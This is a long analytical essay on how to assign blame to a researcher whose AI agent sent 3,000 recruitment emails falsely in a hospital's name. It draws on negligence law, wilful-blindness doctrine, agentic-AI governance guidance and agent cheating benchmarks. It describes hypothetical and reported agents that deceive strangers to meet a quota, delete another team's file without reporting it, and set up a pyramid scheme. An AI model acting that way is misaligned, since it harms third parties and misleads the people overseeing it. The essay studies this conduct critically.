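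Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar result using Promise Theory, which describes a system by what each of its independent parts undertakes to do. Under this theory, whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it. For example, when a language model proposes an action, the agent software decides whether to carry it out. Burgess therefore assigns responsibility for each choice to the part of the system that made it, but also gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" and the end user the final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. These claims are hard to reconcile if responsibility means blame, but easier if the first is about causes and the others are about who must answer for the result. Burgess addresses culpability more directly in suggesting that proof of negligent operating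 policies might shift the balance of blame.

That suggestion points to a better account than a simple transfer. The agent's lack of responsibility increased the care Dr A owed, and she is to blame to the extent that she fell short of it. If a colleague had given the same instruction to a competent human assistant, the colleague could reasonably have expected the assistant to recognise impersonation as wrong and to worry about being caught. Dr A had less reason to expect such restraint from an agent, so she had to set limits that the assistant would not have needed.

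If the agent's blame simply passed to its principal, Dr A would be as guilty as someone who had posed as a hospital, however careful she had been. If delegating instead raised the care she owed, she would be guilty of delegating carelessly, and could have avoided blame by taking proper precautions. The second result is fairer, though it means that sometimes, when a careful principal has bad luck, no one is to blame for what the agent did.

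### Accepted practice when the practice is new

The American rule requires a "significant departure from accepted practice", so a panel has to identify a practice, show that the research community accepts it and decide that the respondent fell well short of it. A panel can usually do this for the supervision of students. But Dr A could argue that there is no agreed way to supervise an agent with a mailbox, so she had no accepted practice to depart from.

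The argument depends on defining the practice by the tool used. Researchers who recruit human participants are generally expected to say who is running the study, and ethics committees commonly review recruitment messages in advance. The hospital emails would violate those expectations whether an agent, an assistant or a mail-merge program sent them. A panel needs a new practice only for questions that the old ones leave open, such as how many of an agent's messages a researcher should read.

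Even a habit shared across a field may be too lax. The classic authority is Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey and each lost a barge. A government weather station had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds that evening, but the tugs did not receive it because their radios, which belonged to the crew, were not working. The owner had not supplied or supervised them. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios.

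Hand rejected that defence. He wrote that reasonable care is usually common care, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and could warn a tug's crew of dangers they had no other way to discover. The court held the tugs liable.

An approval step is an even easier precaution than a radio if the agent's software already has one, because Dr A would not have had to buy anything. Hand had evidence that the forecast would have made a difference, since both tug masters said they would have turned back for shelter. To decide whether the lack of a check caused the harm, a panel should likewise ask what Dr A would have seen if she had looked. A glance at the first email would have been enough if it contained the hospital's name, but an early check would have missed a name that first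 appeared in the two-thousandth.

The decision has limits as a precedent. Hand noted that tugs had no general custom about radios, since some had them and some did not. He therefore only had to prefer the more careful owners to the rest, and his broader statement about a whole trade went further than the case required. The case was also about who should pay. The American misconduct rule, unlike Hand's standard, ties a finding of misconduct to accepted practice, so an American panel can't simply replace that practice with a better one. A Danish or Norwegian panel has more room to do so because it asks about gross negligence.

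Dr A could also argue that the recipients were free to telephone the hospital. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court rejected a similar defence in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries even though users could check them and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The ruling concerned liability, but the point also applies to care. The recipients had less reason than Dr A to suspect a problem, and they had not chosen to take part in her experiment with delegation.

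### Official guidance as evidence of the standard

American courts may take some time to settle what care an agent's user owes. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts had warned that existing law might not cover rogue agents. Until there are more rulings, official guidance is some of the best evidence of what a careful principal does.

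This guidance is not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe theirs as general and not legal advice. Compliance with the Singapore framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. Both documents are mainly for organisations, and some of their recommendations, such as making an agent prove cryptographically that nobody has changed its code, are far beyond what one researcher could do. A panel should not find Dr A negligent just because she missed an item on a long list for security engineers.

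The strongest evidence of the care required comes from recommendations that appear in both documents and impose little burden. These are to give an agent the least access it needs, require human approval before actions that are serious or hard to reverse, keep logs, and introduce agents gradually. In announcing the joint guidance, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, particularly stressed that agents should not get broad or unrestricted access. Singapore's officials and six agencies from five other countries recommended much the same precautions within four months of each other, so the precautions are hard to dismiss as eccentric. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies, so it gives some indication of what businesses consider workable.

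The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is too strict to serve as a test of blame. Under that standard, anyone who let an agent make an important purchase would be negligent, however closely they supervised it. The advice is sensible for preventing security failures, and a panel can treat it as a reason for extra care with riskier tasks. Writing to thousands of strangers about a survey is probably one of those tasks, especially if people might reply with medical details.

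The date also matters, because a principal who set up an agent in December 2025 could not have followed guidance that appeared in 2026. By late July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was again advising organisations not to assume that agents would always behave as intended, and the gym incident prompted another reminder in August. Dr A's claim that careful people had not yet worked out what to do is weaker the later her Monday fell.

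### The Hand formula

Hand later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), another case about a lost barge, he compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose an hour of checking would have cost Dr A's project $60, and without it there was a 4% chance of a $20,000 loss. The expected loss was 0.04 × $20,000 = $800, much more than the cost of checking, so she should have spent the hour.

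The estimates could be quite wrong without changing this result. If the loss is $20,000, the hour of checking is worth its $60 cost as long as the probability of the loss is above 0.3%. If the probability is 4%, the hour is worth its cost for any loss above $1,500. These figures assume that checking would certainly prevent the loss, but with a 4% chance of a $20,000 loss, an hour that caught only 7.5% of problems would still save an expected $60.

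The formula can also show when to stop checking. Suppose that each hour of checking removes 80% of the remaining risk. The first hour saves $640 and leaves an expected loss of $160. The second saves another $128. A third would save less than $26 and cost $60, so Dr A could reasonably stop after two hours, with an expected loss of $32.

The 4% is the least reliable number. It is the share of test runs in which the model broke a rule, and many broken rules do no harm, so the chance of a $20,000 loss may have been much lower. The chance could also have been higher, because the tests may not have included a tight deadline and a real mailbox. The break-even figure of 0.3% is more useful, because a panel only has to decide whether the real chance was above it.

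The formula also leaves out several things that matter to blame:

- Some harms have no obvious price. The $20,000 has to cover the privacy of 40 people and the reputation of a hospital.
- Dr A would have saved the $60, while strangers bore the risk. Most people would judge her more harshly than someone who gambled with their own money.
- Deceiving people wrongs them even if it costs them nothing. If checking had cost $900, the formula would have excused her from doing it, but she would still have had no right to start a task that she expected to involve deception.
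- A principal may have better options than one hour of checking. Dr A could have written the email herself in ten minutes and let the agent choose only the recipients.
- The formula does not measure state of mind. It can show that she was careless, but not that she knew of the risk, and it has no threshold for gross negligence. A precaution that costs less than a tenth of the expected loss does at least suggest a serious omission.

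Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. It still seems adequate for judging culpability. If Dr A had spent her two hours and the harm had come from the remaining risk, worth $32 in expected loss, a panel should clear her. Hawthorne's doubt is more serious for compensation, which the victims might still deserve.

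### When nobody can read everything

Dr A might reply that she could not have read 3,000 emails. Reading them at 30 seconds each would have taken 25 hours and cost $1,500, almost twice the expected loss, so the Hand formula would not require it. IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "impractical at scale", and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

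But Dr A did not have to read all the emails. If at least 5% of them had mentioned the hospital, a random sample of 60 would have had about a 95% chance of including one, and she could have read the sample in half an hour. A sample is much worse at finding rare faults. If only one email in 1,000 had mentioned the hospital, the chance would have been about 6%. The sample would also have had to come from the whole run, because an agent can change its behaviour as a deadline approaches. To prevent harm, she would have had to read it before the emails went out.

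The volume was also partly her own choice. She could have limited the agent to 100 emails a day, or made it use a single approved text so that she had only one to check. A principal who sets up more activity than anyone can supervise cannot use the volume as a complete excuse. Large-scale delegation is objectionable when nobody can undo the agent's actions. An agent can safely sort a million files if it works on copies and the owner can restore the originals.

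Human approval can fail because people get tired and stop paying attention. IMDA warns of this alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. It recommends short, clear approval requests and regular audits of the reviewers. Version 1.5 of its framework also recommends that organisations monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. The company LatticeFlow AI explains, in a list of controls based on the framework, that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping and a short review time may indicate automation bias.

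These measures help a panel decide whether an approval step was genuine. If Dr A had approved 3,000 emails in ten minutes, she would have spent a fifth of a second on each, and her approval would be worth very little. A low override rate is harder to interpret because the agent may just have been doing well. An organisation could check the reviewer's attention by occasionally putting a bad message into the queue and seeing whether the reviewer stops it.

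A principal can also have a second AI check the first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this in several forms, including a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. How much it helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first agent causes harm in 4% of runs. If the checker misses one harmful run in ten, the risk falls to 0.4% and the expected loss to $80. If the checker uses the same model and misses half the harmful runs, the risk falls only to 2% and the expected loss to $400. A panel should ask whether the checker was a different model, whether it saw the actual messages or only the first agent's summary, and whether anyone had tested it on similar work.

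A tested checker would count in Dr A's favour even if it failed, just as a reasonable review protected the Danish grant applicants. It would not be enough for every task, though. The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate stakes, but for high stakes they want a human to approve the action as well. They also want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide when human approval is necessary. Dr A could have used a second AI to read all 3,000 emails, but she should have decided for herself what the agent could send without asking her.

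## What the principal knew about the risk

The precautions Dr A left out may show that she was careless, but not that she knew of any danger. The main evidence that she knew is the test report, which gave a 4% rate of broken rules. Suppose that a colleague, Dr B, gave the same agent the same instruction on the same day, with the same result, but had never read the report. A panel would have to decide whether the difference in what they knew should change the verdict.

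### How specific the knowledge must be

Almost everyone who uses AI knows that AI systems make mistakes. Dr A knew, more specifically, that this model breaks rules. She may also have realised that it might break them in this task, and after she opened the complaint on Thursday she knew that it had.

The Office of Research Integrity will not accept a finding of recklessness unless the respondent knew of a risk "under the particular circumstances", but its guidance does not specify how particular the knowledge has to be. If it were enough to know that AI systems err, the requirement would exclude hardly anyone. Requiring Dr A to know that the agent was posing as a hospital would leave no room for recklessness, because anyone who knew that would be acting knowingly. The committee should adopt a reading between these two and look for a fact, known to the principal, that connected the general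 danger to the task.

The Danish Board (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) remarked that false AI answers are a known problem. The remark concerns what researchers can be expected to know, which suits a test of gross negligence, so the Board did not need to find out what Hans Bonde had in mind when he used the tool. An American committee could use the same point only as indirect evidence that a researcher who used a chatbot in 2025 had probably heard that chatbots invent references. Even in Denmark, general knowledge did not settle the matter, since the Board made the same remark in the case where it cleared the grant applicants.

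The remark also fits Dr A's case badly, because it concerns false answers and her agent did not give her one. Someone may know that chatbots invent references without having heard that an agent might deceive strangers to reach a target.

What Dr A learned from the report depends on which rules the model had broken. If the model had saved files in the wrong folders, the report gave her little reason to expect deception, but if it had lied to outsiders to fill a quota, the report described almost exactly the risk she took. The 4% figure is the same in both cases, so a panel needs to read the report itself and find out how much of it she read.

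She comes closest to fitting ORI's phrase if she realised on Monday that 200 participants by Friday was a difficult target and that this agent might cheat to reach it. The US rule refers to a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and does not require the respondent to have foreseen the particular false figure. By analogy, foreseeing some kind of deception should be enough, even if she never thought of a hospital.

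If the principal lets the agent carry on after reading the complaint, she is acting knowingly, rather than merely with knowledge of a risk. The complaint had been in the mailbox since Tuesday, but she didn't know what it said until she read it. Her failure to look sooner should be considered under her duty to monitor the agent.

She may also say that she had read the report and forgotten it. People know many things they are not thinking about, and ORI's definition requires a known risk but does not specify that the person must have been thinking about it. If a simple question on Monday, such as whether the model ever broke rules, would have reminded her of the report, a committee could reasonably find that she still knew. It would have more trouble showing indifference, since it is hard to be indifferent to something one is not thinking about. She would probably not count as reckless under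 the Model Penal Code, which requires that a person "consciously disregards" the risk.

### Being sure that some run will go wrong

A principal who knows only a percentage from a test report has statistical knowledge of the risk. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that an activity will harm someone at some point from knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person. A company that builds enough tall towers can be practically certain that a worker will die on one of them, but few people would say that it kills knowingly. A foreman who sends a worker onto scaffolding that he knows will collapse is in a very different position, even though he may be no more certain than the company that someone will die.

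Suppose Dr A gives her agent 20 separate tasks, each with a 4% chance of a broken rule. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 go well is 0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.44. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. A breach somewhere becomes more likely than not at the seventeenth run, and after 100 runs its probability is 98%. Yet whenever she starts a run, there is a 96% chance that this one will be fine, and she has no idea which will fail.

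The near-certainty comes from the number of runs, not from a higher risk in any one of them. If 20 researchers ran one task each, the chance of at least one breach would also be 56%, and nobody would accuse all 20 of knowing about it. It would be strange to treat the same tasks as knowing wrongdoing because one person had set them all. Under the US rule, then, Dr A's knowledge of the statistics can establish that she knew of a risk, which could make her reckless if she was indifferent to it, but not that she knew what the agent was doing in the recruitment task.

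Running many tasks does affect how she should behave. If she runs 20 tasks, an hour spent writing a fixed text for the agent's emails protects all 20, so she has less excuse for skipping it than someone who runs one. She also needs to justify the whole series. A builder can point out that the towers are useful, that the workers know the job is dangerous and that the firm follows safety rules, but the people who received the hospital emails had not agreed to any risk.

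A test run usually means a whole task from start to finish, so the 4% applies once to the recruitment task, however many emails it involved. Applying it to each of the 3,000 messages would wrongly suggest that a breach was certain.

The runs may not be independent either. A hypothetical model might always break rules on a certain 4% of instructions and never on the rest. If Dr A picked an instruction at random and used it 20 times with this model, her chance of at least one breach would be 4%, not 56%. For similar tasks, the true figure probably lies between the two. Such clustering also makes the first breach much more informative. With this model, one breach would mean that every later run with that instruction would fail too, so a principal who saw a breach and ran the same instruction again could not plead that the risk was only 4%.

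### What test results tell a principal

Until recently it was hard for an ordinary user to compare agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, now gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The lowest rate is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If those rates held in use and the runs were independent, 20 or 100 tasks would have these chances of at least one breach:

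| Rate per run | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 15% | 55% |
| 4% | 56% | 98% |
| 8% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 62.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The range is so wide that a principal who knows only that "AI agents cheat" knows very little about a particular agent. Knowing the developer does not help much either, since Gray Swan gives another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, a rate of 8.0%. A principal who set up an agent in November 2026 could not have seen these results, but one who had seen them and still chose a model near the top of the range would find it hard to deny knowing of a risk.

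The cheating in these tests is fairly close to what Dr A's agent did. It includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

An average can hide the circumstances that ORI asks about. A model could score 4% over 25 scenarios by cheating in 4% of the runs in each one, or by cheating in every run of a single scenario and never in the other 24. If Dr A's report broke down its results and the one bad scenario involved filling a quota by a deadline, she had been warned about her own task. If that scenario involved repairing software, she could fairly say that the report had seemed reassuring.

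Cheating rates in test scenarios also don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use. A test can detect cheating only if the scenario gives the agent some way to cheat, and many everyday tasks may offer fewer opportunities. The rate depends on how the instructions are worded, too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cyber security tasks and found that measured cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions forbade it in increasingly strong terms, although four of the models cheated more when told not to. Dr A's agent had no such instruction, so she would have learned little even from a test in which a model with strict instructions never cheated.

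Measured cheating rates can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Dr A therefore could not assume that the real rate was below 4%. She also could not dismiss the tests as irrelevant to email. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

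A panel can say that a principal knew of a risk even if she did not know the true rate. A driver who has felt the brakes slip twice knows of a risk but cannot put a number on it. The rate matters more to how large a risk the principal thought she was taking. If Dr A honestly believed that the agent would behave better with a real mailbox than in a test, the panel should ask why she believed it.

### Choosing not to find out

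Dr B's simple defence is that he did not know of the risk. Its strength depends on why he did not read the report.

Wilful blindness means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. The US Supreme Court explained the doctrine in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American company. It bought a rival's fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed the rival's patent.

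The Court held that a company is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows that their actions infringe it. But the Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

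The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's weaker test for knowledge, which was deliberate indifference to a known risk. ORI now defines recklessness in almost the same words, which is consistent with the ruling because both treat such indifference as less than knowledge. An ORI committee therefore rarely needs the doctrine of willful blindness to find misconduct. Anyone who believes that a fact is highly probable already knows of a risk, and avoiding confirmation is good evidence of indifference to it. The doctrine would matter only if the committee wanted to find that the respondent acted knowingly rather than recklessly, and ORI's guidance does not mention the doctrine.

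Suppose somebody sent Dr B the test report and advised him to read it before using the agent, but he deleted it unread because he expected bad results and did not want to have to add an approval step. He was wilfully blind to the report's contents, so a panel can fairly treat him as if he had read it. That puts him in the same position as Dr A. He still did not know that the agent would pose as a hospital, because he could not have learned that from the report. He would have been wilfully blind to the impersonation itself only if he had strongly suspected it and then avoided confirming it, for example by turning off the log of sent messages.

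If he left the report unopened because he gets 50 emails a day, he did not deliberately avoid anything, so he does not meet the Court's test. Under the Model Penal Code, which does not require avoidance, someone knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. Dr A's 4% does not count as knowledge that her agent would break a rule under either test, because 4% is not a high probability.

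Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that wilfully blind people are as culpable as people who know. Justice Anthony Kennedy doubted this in his *Global-Tech* dissent, where he compared a lawyer who knowingly arranges for a client to lie in court with one who avoids finding out whether the client is lying. Perhaps a wilfully blind person's culpability depends on why they stayed ignorant. Dr A might decide not to open the survey replies because they contain medical details, and that would be a good reason even if the replies also contained the first signs of trouble.

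Alexander Sarch has tried to work out when courts are right to treat wilful ignorance as equal in culpability to knowledge. The *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), from his book on the subject, notes that courts often invoke equal culpability but rarely examine it. He defends a narrower version, which *Knowledge by Any Other Name* sets out in two steps. First, the person foresees a risk in what they plan to do, knows that they could investigate without undue harm, and breaches a duty to inform themselves by deciding not to. Later, they go ahead, acting recklessly about the same risk. Ferzan, in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, summarises the argument as holding that the two faults together are equivalent to knowledge. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* says the argument rests on the theory that culpability consists in insufficient regard, roughly giving too little weight to other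 people's interests.

Sarch's account explains why the reason for not reading matters. The Dr B who deleted the report to avoid an approval step cared too little about the recipients both when he deleted it and when he started the agent. The account is less convincing when the suspicion was slight. If he had thought there was a 10% chance that the agent would deceive someone and skipped a report he could have read in ten minutes, he would have committed both faults, but he would still seem less culpable than someone who watches the agent pose as a hospital and lets it continue. Sarch can reply that only a serious enough breach of the duty to investigate makes him as culpable as someone who knew. A panel would then have to decide how serious the breach must be, and the Supreme Court's requirement of a high probability is easier to apply.

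Many principals stay ignorant of a risk by repeatedly putting off reading about it, without ever taking a deliberate step to avoid knowing. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) argues that the traditional doctrine deals badly with lawyers and accountants who recklessly let their ignorance of a client's fraud continue, and proposes a further principle for people who do so repeatedly. That principle could apply to Dr B if he used agents every week and each time noticed but ignored a warning that new test results were available. Ignoring one warning might be an oversight, but by the tenth he would have accepted not knowing the results.

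### Whether an unnoticed risk can be anyone's fault

If Dr B had never received the report and never asked himself whether the agent might deceive anyone, he would not have been reckless under ORI's rule. A Danish or Norwegian panel could still find him grossly negligent, which raises the question of whether he would deserve the blame.

Dr B would not be culpable on the view Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They argue that people are culpable for the risks they choose to impose on others, and that a choice has to be judged by what the person believed when making it. Nothing Dr B believed on Monday gave him a reason to stop. He would have had to think of the risk to do better, and he could not decide to think of something that had not occurred to him.

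Alexander and Ferzan also attack the reasonable person standard. A reasonable person with all of Dr B's beliefs and thoughts at that moment would miss the risk too, but if the reasonable person knows everything, every harmful act will look negligent. The panel has to choose some point in between, and they see no principled way for it to do so.

H. L. A. Hart had defended the opposite view in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961). He thought paying attention is something people can do or fail to do, like keeping their temper. He asked whether the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether this person, with his own capacities, could have taken them. If both are true, "I didn't think" describes the fault and does not excuse it. The second question protects people who could not have done better, such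 as someone too ill to concentrate.

Alexander and Ferzan can reply that a general ability to notice risks does not show that Dr B could have noticed this one on Monday, when his mind was on something else. This is a fair point, but the same reasoning would excuse a man who lost his temper, since nobody can show that he could have kept it at that moment. Most people still blame him. Hart saw no reason to be more sceptical about attention than about self-control.

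George Sher gives a different reason for blame in *Who Knew?* (2009), arguing that people can be responsible for things they were not aware of. One of his examples is a woman who leaves the family dog in a hot car and forgets about it while dealing with a problem at her children's school. For Sher, a person can be responsible for such a lapse if it falls below a standard that applied to them and comes from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are. If Dr B failed to think about the recipients because strangers' inboxes do not matter much to him, his inattention would reflect an attitude that a panel could reasonably hold against him.

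Lapses do not always come from bad attitudes. The woman in the example may love her dog, and Dr B may be a considerate man who was preoccupied. Sher's account covers both cases, since a tendency to become preoccupied can be part of someone's character, but people do not choose such tendencies any more than they choose their momentary thoughts. A misconduct panel would also struggle to judge a respondent's character from one recruitment project.

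Hart's account gives a panel the most usable questions of the three and is well suited to delegation. Alexander and Ferzan's argument is strongest for a single moment, such as a driver's glance at the wrong mirror. But Dr B had from Monday to Thursday, and he could have thought about the agent when he wrote the instruction, when he gave it the mailbox, and whenever he wondered how recruitment was going. Even if he could not have noticed the risk at one particular moment, it is hard to believe that he had no fair opportunity to notice it in three days. Most of his fault also consists of omissions, and *Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan on Omissions and Normative Ignorance* (2021) contends that their own views on omissions should have made them doubt some of their theory's basic claims.

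They are right, though, that not noticing a danger differs from noticing it and going ahead. If Dr A thought about the danger on Monday, she put her own convenience above other people's interests, whereas Dr B did not weigh those interests. That is a reason to give his fault a different name and usually a milder response. Calling it gross negligence does this better than defining recklessness widely enough to include him.

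### Earlier choices

Even Alexander and Ferzan could accept blaming Dr B through what philosophers call tracing, which follows blame back from the harm to an earlier choice that the person made with enough awareness. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of seeing a pedestrian in time, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith analysed cases in which somebody fails to learn something, or makes themselves less able to learn it, and later does harm because of that ignorance.

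Suppose that Dr B's department had offered a one-hour course in October on how AI agents go wrong. He knew what it covered and knew he would soon use an agent, but he skipped it to finish a paper. By Monday he had forgotten about the course, and the risk never occurred to him. Under tracing, he was at fault in October, when he skipped the course. Sarch's account of wilful blindness also requires him to have acted recklessly on the day he started the agent.

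A panel that relies on the earlier choice must show that the choice was itself blameworthy. If Dr B missed the course because he never noticed the invitation, tracing only replaces one unnoticed risk with another, and the panel must find a still earlier choice or fall back on Hart. The panel must also show that the course could have changed what Dr B did. An hour on invented references would probably not have stopped him from giving an agent a mailbox, but an hour on agents that deceive people to meet targets might have.

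Manuel Vargas argues more generally in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often cannot reasonably foresee where an ordinary earlier choice will lead. When Dr B skipped the course in October, he could hardly have predicted emails in a hospital's name, but he could have predicted that he would supervise agents less well. That seems specific enough for some blame, provided the panel bases the degree of blame on what he could foresee then and not on the 40 people who later sent in their medical details.

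ORI's definition makes tracing difficult because it covers only what someone does in the research itself, which does not include skipping a course. A committee would have to argue that what Dr B knew in October still counted as knowledge on Monday, the same argument it would need against a Dr A who had forgotten the report. Gross negligence allows a simpler approach, because a Danish or Norwegian panel can treat the missed course as one way Dr B failed to prepare for a task he knew was coming.

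## Goals, vague instructions and harm nobody asked for

Dr A asked her agent for 200 participants by Friday, and it sent 3,000 emails in the name of a hospital she had never mentioned. She may not have imagined that it would do this. But people also give a delegate only a target when they would rather not say how they expect the delegate to reach it, so a panel has to decide whether she expected something like this without saying so.

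### From an order to a surprise

A principal can order a harm, hint at it, foresee it as practically certain, foresee it as possible, or not foresee it at all. The table applies these five possibilities to the deception in Dr A's case, with Monday's facts changed to fit each one.

| Relation to the deception | Dr A on Monday | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it | Tells the agent to write as the hospital | Intention |
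| Hints at it | Remarks that people always answer hospitals, hoping the agent will act on it | Intention, if a panel can prove the hope |
| Foresees it as practically certain | Sets a number that she knows only deception can produce, and expects the agent to produce it | Knowledge, and often intention |
| Foresees it as possible | Thinks the agent might deceive people and starts it anyway | Recklessness, if she is indifferent to the risk |
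| Does not foresee it | Never considers how the agent will persuade people | Gross negligence, negligence or no fault |

The hard cases are those in which a person gives the agent only a hint or a goal. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), the philosopher Antony Duff suggested testing for intention by asking whether the person would have considered the action a failure if the result had not come about. By this test, the original Dr A did not intend the impersonation, because she would have got everything she wanted if the agent had recruited 200 people with honest emails.

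The Dr A who hinted would have been pleased with honest emails too, but she intended deception if honesty wasn't enough. The law can treat a conditional intention as a real one. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker had the intent the statute required even though he meant to kill or seriously injure drivers only if they refused to hand over their cars.

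Hints are hard to prove because people use them to leave room for denial. In a cheating experiment described in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), a participant told a machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The machine was reporting die rolls and could earn more only by misreporting them, so the only sensible reading of the hint was a request to cheat. Dr A's remark about hospitals is more ambiguous, since she could say that she was only explaining why her own emails got so few replies. A panel would need other evidence, such as how she reacted to the first draft that used the hospital's name.

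A principal who sets a bare goal and thinks "I don't care how" has no particular means in mind, so it would be a stretch to say she intends whichever one the agent picks. Her attitude is closer to the indifference in the Office of Research Integrity's definition of recklessness. The exception is a goal nobody could reach honestly. Suppose Dr A asks for 200 people with a disease that she knows only 60 people in the country have. She cannot tell whether the agent will invent patients or sign up healthy people, but she knows a full list must contain falsehoods. Unless she expects the agent to report that it fell short, she intends some falsehood, even if she leaves the choice of which to the agent. English criminal law would allow a jury to find intention here, because she realised the result was virtually certain.

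A panel could check whether Dr A's actual target was like this by looking up how many people had accepted the project's earlier invitations. To get 200 participants from 3,000 emails, the agent needed 6.7% of the recipients to agree. If one person in ten had accepted before, 2,000 honest emails would have been enough. If only one in 200 had, she would have needed 40,000, and a panel could fairly ask what she thought the agent would do instead.

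In the experiment in *Robbing Peter to pay Paul?*, principals set profit targets for agents who could take money from a charity and give it to the principal. A large proportion of principals chose targets the agents could reach without taking anything from the charity.

### Acting through an innocent agent

In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone who does the criminal act without the guilty mind the crime requires, usually because they do not know what they are taking part in. Under an old rule, a person who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime is treated as having committed it in person.

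*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the rule with the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife had performed the fatal act without knowing about the poison, and Saunders was the one guilty of murder.

The rule attributes an innocent agent's act to someone who already has a guilty mind. It cannot also supply the guilty mind, because the agent has none to attribute. If Saunders had bought the apple without knowing that a stranger had poisoned it, he would have been as innocent as his wife. If the rule did not require a guilty mind, anyone who sent a parcel by courier, believing it to be harmless, would be criminally liable for any harm its contents caused.

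Saunders wanted to kill his wife, and she also did something he had not planned when she chose to share the apple. He was still guilty because he had set out to kill somebody. Dr A's agent departed from her instruction too, but Dr A had not set out to deceive anybody, so there is no guilty intention to which the rule could apply.

In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak persuaded a friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife by leading him to believe, falsely, that she consented. A jury convicted Cogan, although Krook writes that he was not charged. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction but upheld Leak's, because Leak himself knew that she did not consent.

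Under the Model Penal Code, someone who causes an innocent person to do a criminal act needs only the kind of culpability that the offence requires, which may be less than intention. If recklessness is enough, a reckless principal can commit the offence through an innocent person. The NSF's rule on fabrication through other people or tools is similar, since the NSF must still prove the researcher's state of mind.

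An AI agent is not a person, so the rule may not strictly apply to it. This makes little difference to the principal, because someone who uses a tool to commit a crime also acts in person and needs a guilty mind.

### A crime that no human planned

Krook's main concern is an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people to help with it. In the first of five scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on Fiverr, a freelance platform, to set up a company and organise meetings. The scheme is running within weeks, and the user, who never intended a crime, is shocked.

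This could plausibly happen, because the goal of "lots of money" doesn't include obeying the law. Krook quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that when an objective leaves out something people care about, an AI system often finds a solution that pushes the omitted thing to an extreme.

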